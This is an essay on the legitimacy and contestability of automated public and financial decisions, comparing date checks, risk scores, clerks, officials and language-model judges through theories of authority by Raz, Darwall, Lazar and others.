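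In a later book on profiling and stereotypes, Schauer argued that people can't avoid generalising either. The 28-day deadline is itself a generalisation, since whoever set it presumably thought that claimants who miss it have usually stopped qualifying. It works like a risk score with only one feature. An official who doubts the woman's story because people who ignore letters have usually found work is also judging her by what others did.

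The score differs from the deadline in two ways that matter to her. First, she could have found out about the deadline in advance, and would have met it but for the ambulance. Nobody told her how much an unanswered reminder would add to her score, and the amount may change whenever the engineers retrain the model. Second, missing the deadline shows only that her form was late, while the score is an estimate that she no longer qualifies, when in fact she does. Both objections apply to statistical prediction, whether a person or a machine does it. An actuary with a printed table could reach the same 0.86 by hand, and the date check makes no predictions.

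A weaker version of Binns's ideal is still defensible. Nobody can judge a case without any generalisations, but an official can hear the case before he decides which facts matter. When he learns that the woman's sister was collecting the post, he can treat this as relevant even though no form had a space for it. The date check, the risk score and the clerk all work from a list that somebody drew up earlier. A language model accepts whatever the woman types, so this openness doesn't separate all humans from all machines. Binns also recognises that individual justice is in tension with consistency, because an official who never compares cases may decide two identical ones differently.

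### How much human judges differ

Human judges can differ enormously in their decisions. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas takes an example from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A study of the US asylum system found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Applications were allocated to judges at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the gap. If those two judges had each decided the same 100 applications at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83. They were the extremes, so the typical gap was smaller. But being heard by a human would have been little comfort to a refugee assigned to the first judge.

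Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind "noise". Some judges are harsher than others, some are harsh only towards certain people, and the same judge may be harsher after his football team has lost. Sunstein argues that algorithms are free of noise because the same code gives the same answer every day. This is true of the date check but not generally of language models, which can respond differently to the same prompt, as one did in the experiment on explaining computer code. An agency can configure a model to choose the most probable word every time, but two claimants who describe the same hospital stay in different words may still get different decisions.

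Tasioulas objects that not all variation is noise. An official who excuses hospital patients but refuses people who forgot is treating different cases differently for a reason. He thinks reason requires departing from a rule to prevent an injustice its makers didn't foresee. Whether discretion produces noise therefore depends on whether there are good reasons for exceptions and how reliably officials respond to them. The woman has grounds for complaint here against the official as well, because a colleague might well have excused her form.

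### Conforming to a rule and following it

Tasioulas is more interested in whether a machine can respect the rule of law even when it makes no exceptions. He uses a narrow conception of the rule of law, close to the list of formal virtues that Waldron thought incomplete, and concentrates on the demand that officials decide according to the law as announced. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed testing AI judges only by their results. If a panel of expert lawyers finds a machine's judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, it doesn't matter how the machine produced them. Tasioulas replies that a system can conform to a rule, by deciding as the rule requires, without being guided by it.

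Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations between things such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, not on the rationales that a valid judgment needs. If he is right, the defect is inherent in such systems, and institutions could not fix it by using them better. The date check does not have this defect, because it stops payments on exactly the condition the rule sets.

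Tasioulas thinks the rule of law matters mainly because it respects rational autonomy, people's capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh reasons and act on their own judgement. He then asks whether a decision-maker must have this capacity to respect it fully in others. For some of what the rule of law protects, it seems not. The woman could plan around a published deadline just as well whether a program or a clerk enforced it, and an agency that ignored its own deadline would upset her plans in either case. If she is also owed someone who understands the rule as a reason and could explain why it applies to her, the date check can't provide that. The clerk could, if he had thought about why the number was 28. Tasioulas says that even if humans are better at realising such a value, that would not settle whether to automate in a particular setting.

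### Language models as judges

Experiments have begun to compare language models with human judges on the same cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They took the design from an experiment on 31 US federal judges that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016 (University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*). The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

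Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes an earlier experiment in which Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a hypothetical car accident. The case had eight versions, which varied where the accident happened, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

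GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. This time sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or the model. So the two experiments don't support the claim that human judges generally favour people they feel sorry for, or show that language models as a class are strict. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, and GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 50% each.

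The 52% figure also needs careful interpretation. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law. If the groups were about equal in size, the judges followed it only about 36% of the time in the other six. That lower rate could reflect a shared preference for a different result as easily as carelessness. The design also can't fully separate the effect of having a rule or a standard from the judges' opinion of what each one required. Because a standard gives judges some latitude, some of their apparent errors may have been legitimate judgement. Posner doubts that strictness is a virtue. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

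Neither experiment shows how a model would treat the woman's plea. Sympathy was legally irrelevant in both, so a decider who ignored it was following the law. Her stay in hospital, however, is relevant to whether the deadline's purpose applies to her. A model could disregard a defendant's sad childhood and still excuse a patient from a deadline. Testing this would require varying a fact that is relevant to a rule's purpose but not to its wording.

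Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, come closer. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers wrote three judgments for each. One was the court's actual judgment, one applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and one relied on grounds that the record didn't support. The researchers then saw which of the three a model's chosen outcome most resembled. Where R is the number of misses closest to the rigid judgment and U the number closest to the unsupported one, they scored each model's tendency as

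(R − U) / (R + U)

A score of +1 means that every miss was too rigid. On the 128 test cases, GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120. Seven of its eight misses were rigid, for a score of 0.75. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 58 times and scored about −0.34, because 39 of its misses rested on unsupported grounds. Eight misses are very few, and for one of the four commercial models the score's margin of error included zero. Still, GPT-5.6 clearly does more than check a date and explain the result eloquently, since it usually reached the outcome of a court that had weighed the circumstances. Its misses tended to be too rigid, like the clerk's.

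Deciding whether somebody has "good cause" for a late form is a looser task, more like deciding whether she behaved reasonably. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 legal questions about reasonableness. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones, but they varied less, sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and were more favourable to the government and to corporations. Favouring the government puts people who dispute an agency's decision at a disadvantage, and uniformity makes this worse. A claimant who loses before one official may win before another, but if every office uses the same model, a second request is likely to face the same bias.

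### The date check, the clerk and the official

| | Date check | Clerk with the rule book | Official with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will two people with the same dates get the same result? | Yes | Yes, unless he slips or cheats | Not necessarily |
| Can the hospital stay change the result? | No | Only if he breaks the rule | Yes |
| Is there room for favouritism or prejudice? | Only through the rule itself | A little | A lot |
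| Can the decider object to the rule? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the decider explain and defend the result? | No | Yes, but he can't change it | Yes, and he can change it |

On most of these questions, the clerk is closer to the date check than to the official. An agency that replaces the clerk with the program takes little from the woman, because he could not have helped her. If it replaces the official, she loses the chance that her reasons will change the result. But she would lose that chance just as completely if the agency kept him and forbade him to make exceptions. An agency that kept the date check could restore the chance by hiring someone to hear appeals. The institution therefore decides whether anyone with power listens to her, just as it decides whether to publish its rules and read its complaints.

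But no policy change could enable the date check or the risk score to object to an instruction or answer for carrying it out. It is still unsettled whether a language model could.

This matters most where the law doesn't settle the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) reproduces an argument by Eric Alston and William Lehr that judging cannot be reduced to computation in three kinds of case: those that are new, those where even settled facts don't show which side of a legal line they fall on, and those that require weighing things with no common measure. They argue that judges in such cases have to draw on values that people still dispute. "Good cause" is a standard of the second kind. Neither a machine nor an official can be marked wrong when there is no agreed answer, but Posner would still rather have the official. In a close call, he said, "I want a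 human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Someone who cares only about whether the decision procedure is fair has no reason to share that preference.

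## Does authority depend on who decides or on how well?

Theories that base authority on deciding well do not support Posner's preference for a human. The best known is Joseph Raz's "service conception", which holds that people in authority earn their position by helping the people under them act on reasons those people already have.

### Doing better by obeying

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, quote Raz's central test of authority from *The Morality of Freedom*. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to you by treating his directives as binding than by trying to decide for yourself what to do. Their example is a wildlife tour guide who decides when tourists must stop taking photographs and leave. The tourists have an excellent reason to avoid being trampled, and they will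 act on it better if they leave when the guide tells them to.

It matters that they treat the directives as binding. Suppose claimants have to say each year whether they still qualify, and that a claimant who works through the rules alone gets the answer right 80% of the time. A program gets it right 95% of the time. If she accepts the program's answer only when she agrees with it, she will still be right 80% of the time, because she will always end up with the answer she would have given anyway. She benefits from the program's accuracy only if she also accepts answers that look wrong to her. If a is the authority's rate of right answers on some matter and s is her own, a simplified version of the test is

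a > s

The test does not require an authority to be human, so a machine that is accurate enough could pass it. Raz adds that authorities should base their directives on the reasons that already apply to the people under them. A program can do this in the sense that its output varies with those reasons as it should. If an authority must also understand them as reasons, Tasioulas's distinction between conforming to a rule and following it matters again.

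A machine could also have authority over most people but not everyone. Raz thought that authority varies by person and subject. For example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. The woman in the missed-deadline case is in the same position on her own disability, because she knows she still has it, whatever her risk score. The date check counts days at least as well as she does. But nobody can say what counts as a correct answer on whether a hospital stay should excuse a late form.

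A claimant may have a reason to accept a ruling even if it is wrong about her, because a benefits system can't work if claimants are bound only by decisions they agree with. Raz thought much of the case for political authority rests on its ability to coordinate people in this way. But an agency that hears appeals also coordinates people, so this is a reason to accept the agency's final decision, not the program's first one.

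Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, also limits the test to matters on which acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A program that chose better husbands than women choose for themselves would still have no authority over whom anyone married. This limit makes less difference to automated decisions than one might expect, because it protects only a person's own decisions. Nobody thinks the woman should decide whether the agency pays her, so she can't complain that the date check took that decision from her. Where the limit does apply, as with marriage, a human official has no more authority than the program. The limit might matter more if it protected communities' decisions as well as individuals'. Perhaps citizens ought to settle among themselves whether illness excuses a missed deadline, even if a machine would settle it better.

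### The neighbour who is always right

Darwall, who connects respect with people's standing to make demands of one another, objects that Raz's test leaves out this standing. If you would do better by obeying someone, you have a reason to do what he tells you, but it doesn't follow that he has a right to demand it or that you must answer to him if you refuse. Suppose a retired zoologist on the wildlife tour knows more about elephants than the guide does. A tourist who ignored him would be foolish, but she would not have disobeyed anyone.

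Raz thought his account already covered standing. He described his problem as the justification of subjecting one's will to another's and "the normative standing of demands to do so", and he assumed that this included all other problems about authority. His conditions also deal with some of the apparent counterexamples. The skilled investor has no authority over a spendthrift friend's money if it matters more that the friend makes her own financial decisions than that she makes good ones. Raz also thought that political authority generally requires effective power, so someone whom nobody obeys generally lacks political authority, however much he knows. And if the guide fell ill and only the zoologist could get everyone home, it would be natural to say that the others ought to obey the zoologist.

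It is less clear that they would be answerable *to him*. A father may owe it to his children to follow his doctor's orders without owing it to the doctor. Darwall seems right that this kind of accountability needs its own explanation. Raz could accept that and still hold that his theory explains why an authority's directives bind people. Some other theory would then have to explain who may complain when those directives are ignored.

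Suppose that the official at the fifth agency and a language model would always reach the same decision on the same file. Then either both pass Raz's test or both fail it. Darwall's objection applies to humans as well as machines. The woman might have a neighbour who would also always reach the same decisions, and who understands her reasons and recognises her as a person, yet he has no right to stop her benefit. The official has that right because somebody appointed him. So accuracy doesn't give anyone authority. If the official has authority and the model doesn't, this must be because a model can't hold an office, or because nobody entitled to do so gave it one. Whether a model could hold an office depends on whether it could hold itself and others to account, which is disputed. But we can ask of both officials and models who gave them the job, and by what right.

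### What the public must be able to find out

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's theory can't fully account for the authority of democratic decisions, because people may have a moral reason to comply with them apart from how good they tend to be. Seth Lazar bases his account of computational power, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, on a reason of this kind. He holds that, except where the stakes are overwhelming, power over people must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and be held by those with a right to it. He uses "legitimacy" more narrowly than usual, to refer only to the procedures. These include clear rules published in advance, consistent treatment, and ways to challenge decisions and replace those who make them. The right to hold power comes from the community's authorisation, typically through democratic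 processes. Accuracy helps power serve its ends, but it doesn't meet the other two requirements. Lazar thinks that people under a wise and benign dictator still have good reason to overthrow him.

He adds that the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet these requirements. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The constable may be telling the truth, but nobody else can check. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed. A benefits agency with a secret program has a similar problem even if the program treats everyone correctly, because citizens can't tell that it does.

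Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they judge. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to explain how the system works in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. This helps with the worry that people who know how a system works will cheat, since the agency could explain it to their representatives in confidence. But it offers the woman less, because Lazar allows that when a decision is right but the power behind it is illegitimate, the person it affects will often have no valid complaint, although everyone else does. So if the agency was right to stop her benefit, it might owe an explanation to parliament but not to her.

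One objection is that accuracy sometimes matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer the more effective of two treatments even if doctors didn't understand why it worked. Lazar replies that this is reasonable because trials can show that the treatment works, and patients have grounds to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. A benefits agency may instead want to save money, and no trial can establish which excuses it ought to accept. His reply is convincing about which excuses to accept. It is less convincing if the program answers a narrow factual question, such as whether two records belong to the same person, and independent auditors have tested it.

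Rubel and colleagues give accuracy more weight. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who thinks that neither the will of the people nor the quality of decisions is enough by itself to give a decision authority. Voters can approve something terrible, and for most political decisions nobody has enough evidence to know which option is best. On the adapted theory, the better the evidence that a policy is right, the less democratic support it needs. This seems to favour very accurate machines, but the theory also requires that people be able to believe, for good reasons, that the policy is right. An infallible machine that nobody could check would therefore gain no authority from its accuracy.

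### Nothing to obey

Most theories of authority are about when people ought to obey, but the date check doesn't give the woman anything to obey. Her payments stop no matter what she does. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, explores this kind of power through an imaginary virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where the software makes it impossible to break the rules. If someone tries to steal or to hit another person, nothing happens. Nobody there has to threaten or punish anyone, and a duty to obey would be pointless. Yet people could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that the central question is who has the right to govern, meaning to settle, apply and if necessary enforce the rules of an institution. If someone has that right, others have a duty not to resist or interfere.

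This makes Raz's test harder to apply to the woman, because it compares following a directive with deciding for oneself, and she can do neither. She can only accept the result or challenge it. Lazar also thinks people need reasonable opportunities to resist power when the formal limits on it fail. At the fourth agency, a clerk might resist by hiding her file in a drawer. The date check removes that opportunity, so a formal way to challenge its decisions matters more.

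### A kind master

In political philosophy, "republicans" hold that people are unfree if they live under power they can't control, even if whoever holds it never misuses it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes still depends on the master's goodwill, which could end at any time. Republicans call this domination. Someone who must rely on an agency to remain accurate may be in a similar position.

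Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the people who develop and deploy AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration dominate the people those systems affect. Developers and deployers have much more power over decisions, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social structures leave the people affected with little ability to challenge those in power. Maas doesn't think making a system easier to explain is enough to solve this. An explanation doesn't by itself give people any control over those who have power over them.

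On the republican view, human deciders can dominate people too. Suppose the official at the fifth agency excuses every hospital patient, and nobody can overrule him. The woman gets her money, but she will lose it if he takes a dislike to her. She may be less exposed to anybody's whims at the agency with the date check, if it can't change the deadline for particular people. The managers would dominate her if they could change the deadline, or the threshold for a risk score, without having to justify it to anyone who could stop them. She needs some control over those managers, which a more sympathetic decider would not give her.

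Lazar does not rely on this view of freedom, although his conclusions are close to it. He thinks that nobody can remove the possibility of domination, and that it would be undesirable to try. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference and treat equality and collective self-determination as separate values. Appeals lend his view some support, because an appeals officer also has power over the woman, and if she can appeal against him too, somebody else will have the last word. Republicans can reply that control doesn't require an endless series of appeals. Rubel and colleagues describe a test from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, on which authority is legitimate if people can regard decisions that go against them as just "tough luck". The woman might be able to see a refusal that way after a fair appeal, but not if the managers had declined to read her letter.

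### Rule by algorithm

In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) asks what happens if this kind of decision-making becomes common throughout government. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's worry about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If some people make better political decisions than everyone else, it is tempting to let them rule. Algorithms create the same temptation. Danaher accepts that rule by algorithm, or "algocracy", can have many good qualities, but he worries that it reduces people's opportunities to take part in public decisions. He considers two responses, resisting such systems and accommodating them while trying to preserve a role for people. He is somewhat pessimistic, because he thinks neither is likely to succeed without risking other things we value about how societies make decisions.

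In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) reads Danaher's argument as depending on the opacity of algorithms, and replies that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of rulers' obligations to them. For example, a minister who hides his reasons may violate a duty to give them. But algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the standards used to judge human rulers don't apply to them with quite the same force. Critics of algocracy therefore need other arguments.

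Oddly, this implies that secrecy that would make a minister's rule illegitimate might be no fault in the program that replaced him. That may be correct for a political system that an algorithm really does oversee, but people run the benefits agency, and buying software doesn't remove their duties. So Volkov's argument does little to protect the agency, though it suggests that she should direct her complaint at the people there and not at the program.

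### Who could authorise the system?

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways someone might gain the right to hold power over others through an automated system. The first is consent. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but the woman has no way of knowing how a risk score works, and no other agency pays disability benefits. Even where people can choose between providers, the poorest usually have the fewest alternatives. If legitimacy depended on consent, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent may be enough when little is at stake.

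Public reason, an idea from John Rawls, requires the powerful to justify their power by principles that no reasonable citizen would reject. Rawls meant it mainly for the essentials of a constitution, where he thought people could agree. It helps much less with the details of an automated system. Reasonable people can accept the same constitution and still disagree about whether an agency should stop payments at a score of 0.8 or 0.9, because they weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason might work for systems so important that they belong to the basic structure of society, or for groups, such as a profession, whose members share more beliefs.

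Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which every citizen has equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters don't need to understand machine learning. A parliament decides who may sell insurance and what rules they must follow, without setting anyone's premium. It could regulate automated systems in the same way and leave the technical choices to experts. In practice the rich have more political influence than the poor, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

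Stone and Mittelstadt's argument applies only to new power. If the law already allows the agency to enforce the deadline, the agency may not need new permission to replace the clerk with the date check. An outside company that chose the threshold for a risk score would need authorisation, because it would have power over claimants that nobody had given it. But even perfect authorisation might not help the woman much, because she would have one vote among millions on who makes the rules, and a majority might choose a system with no exceptions. Stone and Mittelstadt say that representatives must be open to challenge through means such as elections and appeals, but they don't work out what an individual claimant could demand.

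### Whose decision was it?

The date check has no authority of its own, because it only enforces the agency's deadline. A risk score is less simple, because the engineers who build it, who may work for a contractor, make choices that affect who loses money. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending and informs decisions about detaining them before trial. In the past, people could influence such decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling the engineers to use a different measure of fairness.

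Lazar also describes how governments protected online platforms from liability for pirated material as long as they removed it promptly. The platforms built filters that remove too much, because that is cheaper and safer for them, and in his view they have rewritten copyright law without authority. A contractor who lowered the benefit threshold to impress the agency with savings would be doing something similar. To expose this, Lazar wants an audit trail that shows who made each decision and who authorised them to make it, back to the public.

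Language models are the hardest case. Lazar argues that both the models and the companies that make them exercise power. He describes a training method in which one copy of a model writes pairs of answers and another ranks them against written principles. The developers then use the rankings to train the model further. The principles overlap and conflict, so the model does most of the interpreting. Similarly, if the third agency told its model to excuse late forms "for good cause" without further guidance, the model would in effect decide what counted as good cause.

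That would give the model power, but not necessarily the right to it. On Raz's theory, the model could have authority in its own right if following it helped people act on their reasons. If authority comes from the community, the model has at most whatever the agency was entitled to delegate. If the agency replaced it with another model that made the same decisions, the woman would still have the same complaint against the same people. This suggests that she needs to reach someone at the agency who can reverse the decision or change the model's instructions. She shouldn't have to pursue the contractor as well, since the public gave the agency its powers and the agency chose whom to hire.

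### Is contestability essential?

Republicans have to support the woman's own right to object, because people who can't challenge power don't control it. Darwall's view also supports this right, since having the standing to demand something means little if she has no way to make the demand. Lazar makes contestability part of procedural legitimacy, but he thinks either the affected individuals or the public's representatives could do the challenging. A parliamentary committee that could question the agency and dismiss its managers might satisfy him even if the woman had no appeal of her own.

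On Raz's theory, contestability matters mainly because successful appeals can show where a program does worse than the people it judges, and so where it lacks authority over them. On the theory that Rubel and colleagues adapt from Peter, appeals could also give the public some of the evidence it needs to believe the program is accurate. If authority rests on consent, contestability is optional where little is at stake, because an informed customer with a real choice could accept a cheaper service that offers no appeal. Democratic authorisation requires that citizens can challenge those who make the rules, but it doesn't clearly require a separate appeal for each claimant.

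The theories differ most on what should happen as machines improve. On Raz's theory, appeals would eventually serve mainly to check that the machine was still accurate. A republican would want the woman to have the same appeal whether the agency was wrong in one case in ten or one in a million.

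## What does a person need in order to contest a decision, and what does the law give them?

An appeal does little for someone who can't show that anything went wrong. What she has to show depends on what makes a decision wrong, and even a bank that only wants to lend to people who will repay can go wrong in two ways.

### Three refused applicants

Freiesleben and colleagues start from a fact that the decision maker wants to know and can't observe. For a bank, this is whether an applicant will default. Let y be 1 if she will default and 0 if she will repay. The bank's principle is to refuse people who will default, so the *normatively correct* decision about her, written d\*, is

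d\* = y

where 1 means refuse and 0 means lend. "Normatively" refers only to the bank's own principle, which may or may not be a good one.

Since the bank can't see the future, it has to go by her features x, such as her income and debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with those features defaults, and τ the highest risk the bank will accept. The *epistemically correct* decision is

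d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

This is what the bank's own limit implies, given that information. But the bank doesn't know the true probability either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The *actual* decision therefore applies the same test as the benefits agency's risk score:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose τ is 0.20 and the model gives each of three applicants a risk of 0.24. The bank refuses all three.

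| Applicant | True risk p(x) | What would have happened | Normatively correct refusal? | Epistemically correct refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.15 | She repays | No | No |
| Ben | 0.25 | He repays | No | Yes |
| Carla | 0.15 | She defaults | Yes | No |

Ben is unlucky because he would have repaid, but a quarter of people with his features default, which is more than the bank will risk. Carla will fall ill and default, but nothing in her features indicated this, so the bank was right by accident. Ana has the strongest complaint, because the bank was wrong about both the risk and whether she would repay.

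But none of them can see this table. Ben can't prove that he will repay a loan he hasn't received, and nobody can look up a true probability. They need evidence that stands in for these facts.

### A mistake somewhere nearby

The usual proposal is to give people explanations of how the model works. To see what a person can prove with an explanation, Freiesleben and colleagues trained models on 1,000 German credit records. One model rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. A counterfactual explanation showed that it would have accepted the applicant if they had asked for 1,382.

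The two applications are so similar that the correct decision is presumably the same for both, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the acceptance at 1,382, in which case the bank should refuse the applicant at either amount. Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal like this "somewhere contestable", because there is a wrong decision within some small distance of the person's case. Most models are wrong somewhere, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

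A person can prove even less with another method, LIME. It makes small changes to a person's data, records how the model's estimate moves, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. In LIME's formula for the same applicant, asking for more money improved the chances of getting it. Most people would expect the opposite, and if they are right, the model's estimates are wrong for this applicant or similar ones. But those errors may not have changed anybody's decision. Suppose there is a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability equals x, and the threshold is 0.5. For x above 0.5, the model's estimate is 2 − 2x, which falls as x increases when it should rise. A person at x = 0.6 has a true probability of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.8. Both are above the threshold, so the decision is correct, as it is for everyone within 0.1 of that person.

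A third method, Anchors, finds a short rule that identifies cases where the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever their other details. In the credit records, one such rule combined the state of the applicant's current account with a loan of more than 31 months. All 83 training records that fitted the rule were refused. Someone might object that good savings ought to be enough for a long loan, and ten of the 83 records showed good savings. If the objection is sound, the model was wrong about those ten, but that doesn't show it was wrong about the person objecting.

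All three arguments also assume the person's intuition is correct, but sometimes it is wrong. For example, a bank has good legal reasons to treat two applicants differently if they are identical except that one is 17 and the other 18.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision, by its own standards.

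Wrong data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. Suppose the bank's records show a debt that Ana paid off last year. If she proves she paid it, and the bank's model estimates her risk at 0.15 from the corrected record, the bank can refuse her only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the bank's records about her and the model's result for the corrected data.

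She might also show that equally good models disagree about her. Engineers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers that start the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but differ over individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse Ana while 40 would accept her. If accepting her is epistemically correct, 60 of the models are wrong, and if refusing her is, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

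P(the decision is epistemically incorrect) ≥ min(share that refuse, share that accept)

as long as her data are accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The smaller of two shares can't exceed a half, so this guarantee never shows that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It shows that the outcome depended partly on chance. That is a good reason for a person to look at the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than a false record.

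The last kind of evidence is a relevant fact the model never considered. Ben might have just signed a contract for a permanent job, which would bring his risk well below 0.20. Refusing him was epistemically correct given the bank's information, but would be incorrect once the bank took the contract into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They support it with a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes on average with more information than with less.

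This principle holds in general for the number of mistakes only if the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 15% risk of default on their known features. A bank with a limit of 20% lends to all of them, and 15 default. Further evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 25% risk, and the bank refuses the riskier group. On average, it now makes 2.5 bad loans and turns away 37.5 people who would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 15 to 40. The bank is still better off by its own standards, because a 20% limit makes sense only if it regards a default as four times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the total harm falls from 60 to 47.5. The principle therefore still holds when mistakes are weighted by how much they matter to the bank, but in this example applicants who would have repaid do worse.

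In practice, Ben also has to persuade somebody that his contract matters, because the bank probably has no model that takes it into account. And for some normatively incorrect decisions, no evidence could show the error. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have won the lottery and repaid the loan, even though everything counted against them.

### When the facts are not in dispute

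The woman who missed the benefits deadline could ask the agency with the risk score how many equally good models put her below the threshold of 0.8, check her record for mistakes, and submit her hospital letter as evidence of a fact the model had left out.

At the agency with the date check, she has far fewer grounds for contesting the decision. The dates are correct, there is no estimate to compare with those of other models, and her hospital letter is irrelevant if the agency's principle is simply to stop the benefit when a form is late.

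Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that people also object to the principles themselves. A student might object to a school's rule against using AI in exams, or to how readily the school accuses people of cheating. They set such objections aside, partly because an institution committed to a principle should give way when someone shows that it has misapplied that principle. Better data can't settle the woman's objection to the rule, so she needs someone with the power to change it or make an exception.

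### Enough to get a second look

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. On their view, a person can contest a decision if she has enough information to show a serious possibility of error, so that somebody ought to review it, even if she doesn't yet have enough to get it overturned. By this standard, explanations are more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, but still not very useful.

One of Freiesleben and colleagues' cases is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose poor results on a personality test led to rejections for low-skilled service jobs. To contest them, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work. In other cases it may be enough to show that the outcome would have been different, as when a model would have accepted the same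 applicant if he had been white. The employer should not have taken his race into account, even though this doesn't prove that he would have done the job well and so wouldn't make the rejection incorrect on their definitions. An explanation can therefore be good evidence that a decision was made for an illegitimate reason even when it is poor evidence that the prediction was wrong.

Getting the right counterfactual is difficult, because many are true of any decision and a company can choose to disclose one that does it no harm, such as that Behm would have got the job with a PhD. Checking each suspect feature separately is not enough either. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both white and a man. With n features that each take two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, or 1,023 for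 ten features.

Sometimes it is much easier to find the error by checking the recorded data with the person. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the mistake, but the bank could just show her the record and ask whether it was right.

Knowing which question to ask can take expertise. In another of their cases, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction is a reasonable guess because vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. To challenge the prediction, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose several questions to put to the model, with help from a case worker. The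 number has to be limited because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others.

The woman would learn nothing new by questioning the date check. A case worker might help her more by finding a law that requires the agency to make an exception.

### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, also wants people to be able to question the system, and tries to show how much evidence helps them. He collected 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and benefits. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or formal finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the cases that had ended, people who got some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109. Those who got none succeeded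 in 1 of 11, where public outcry led California to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

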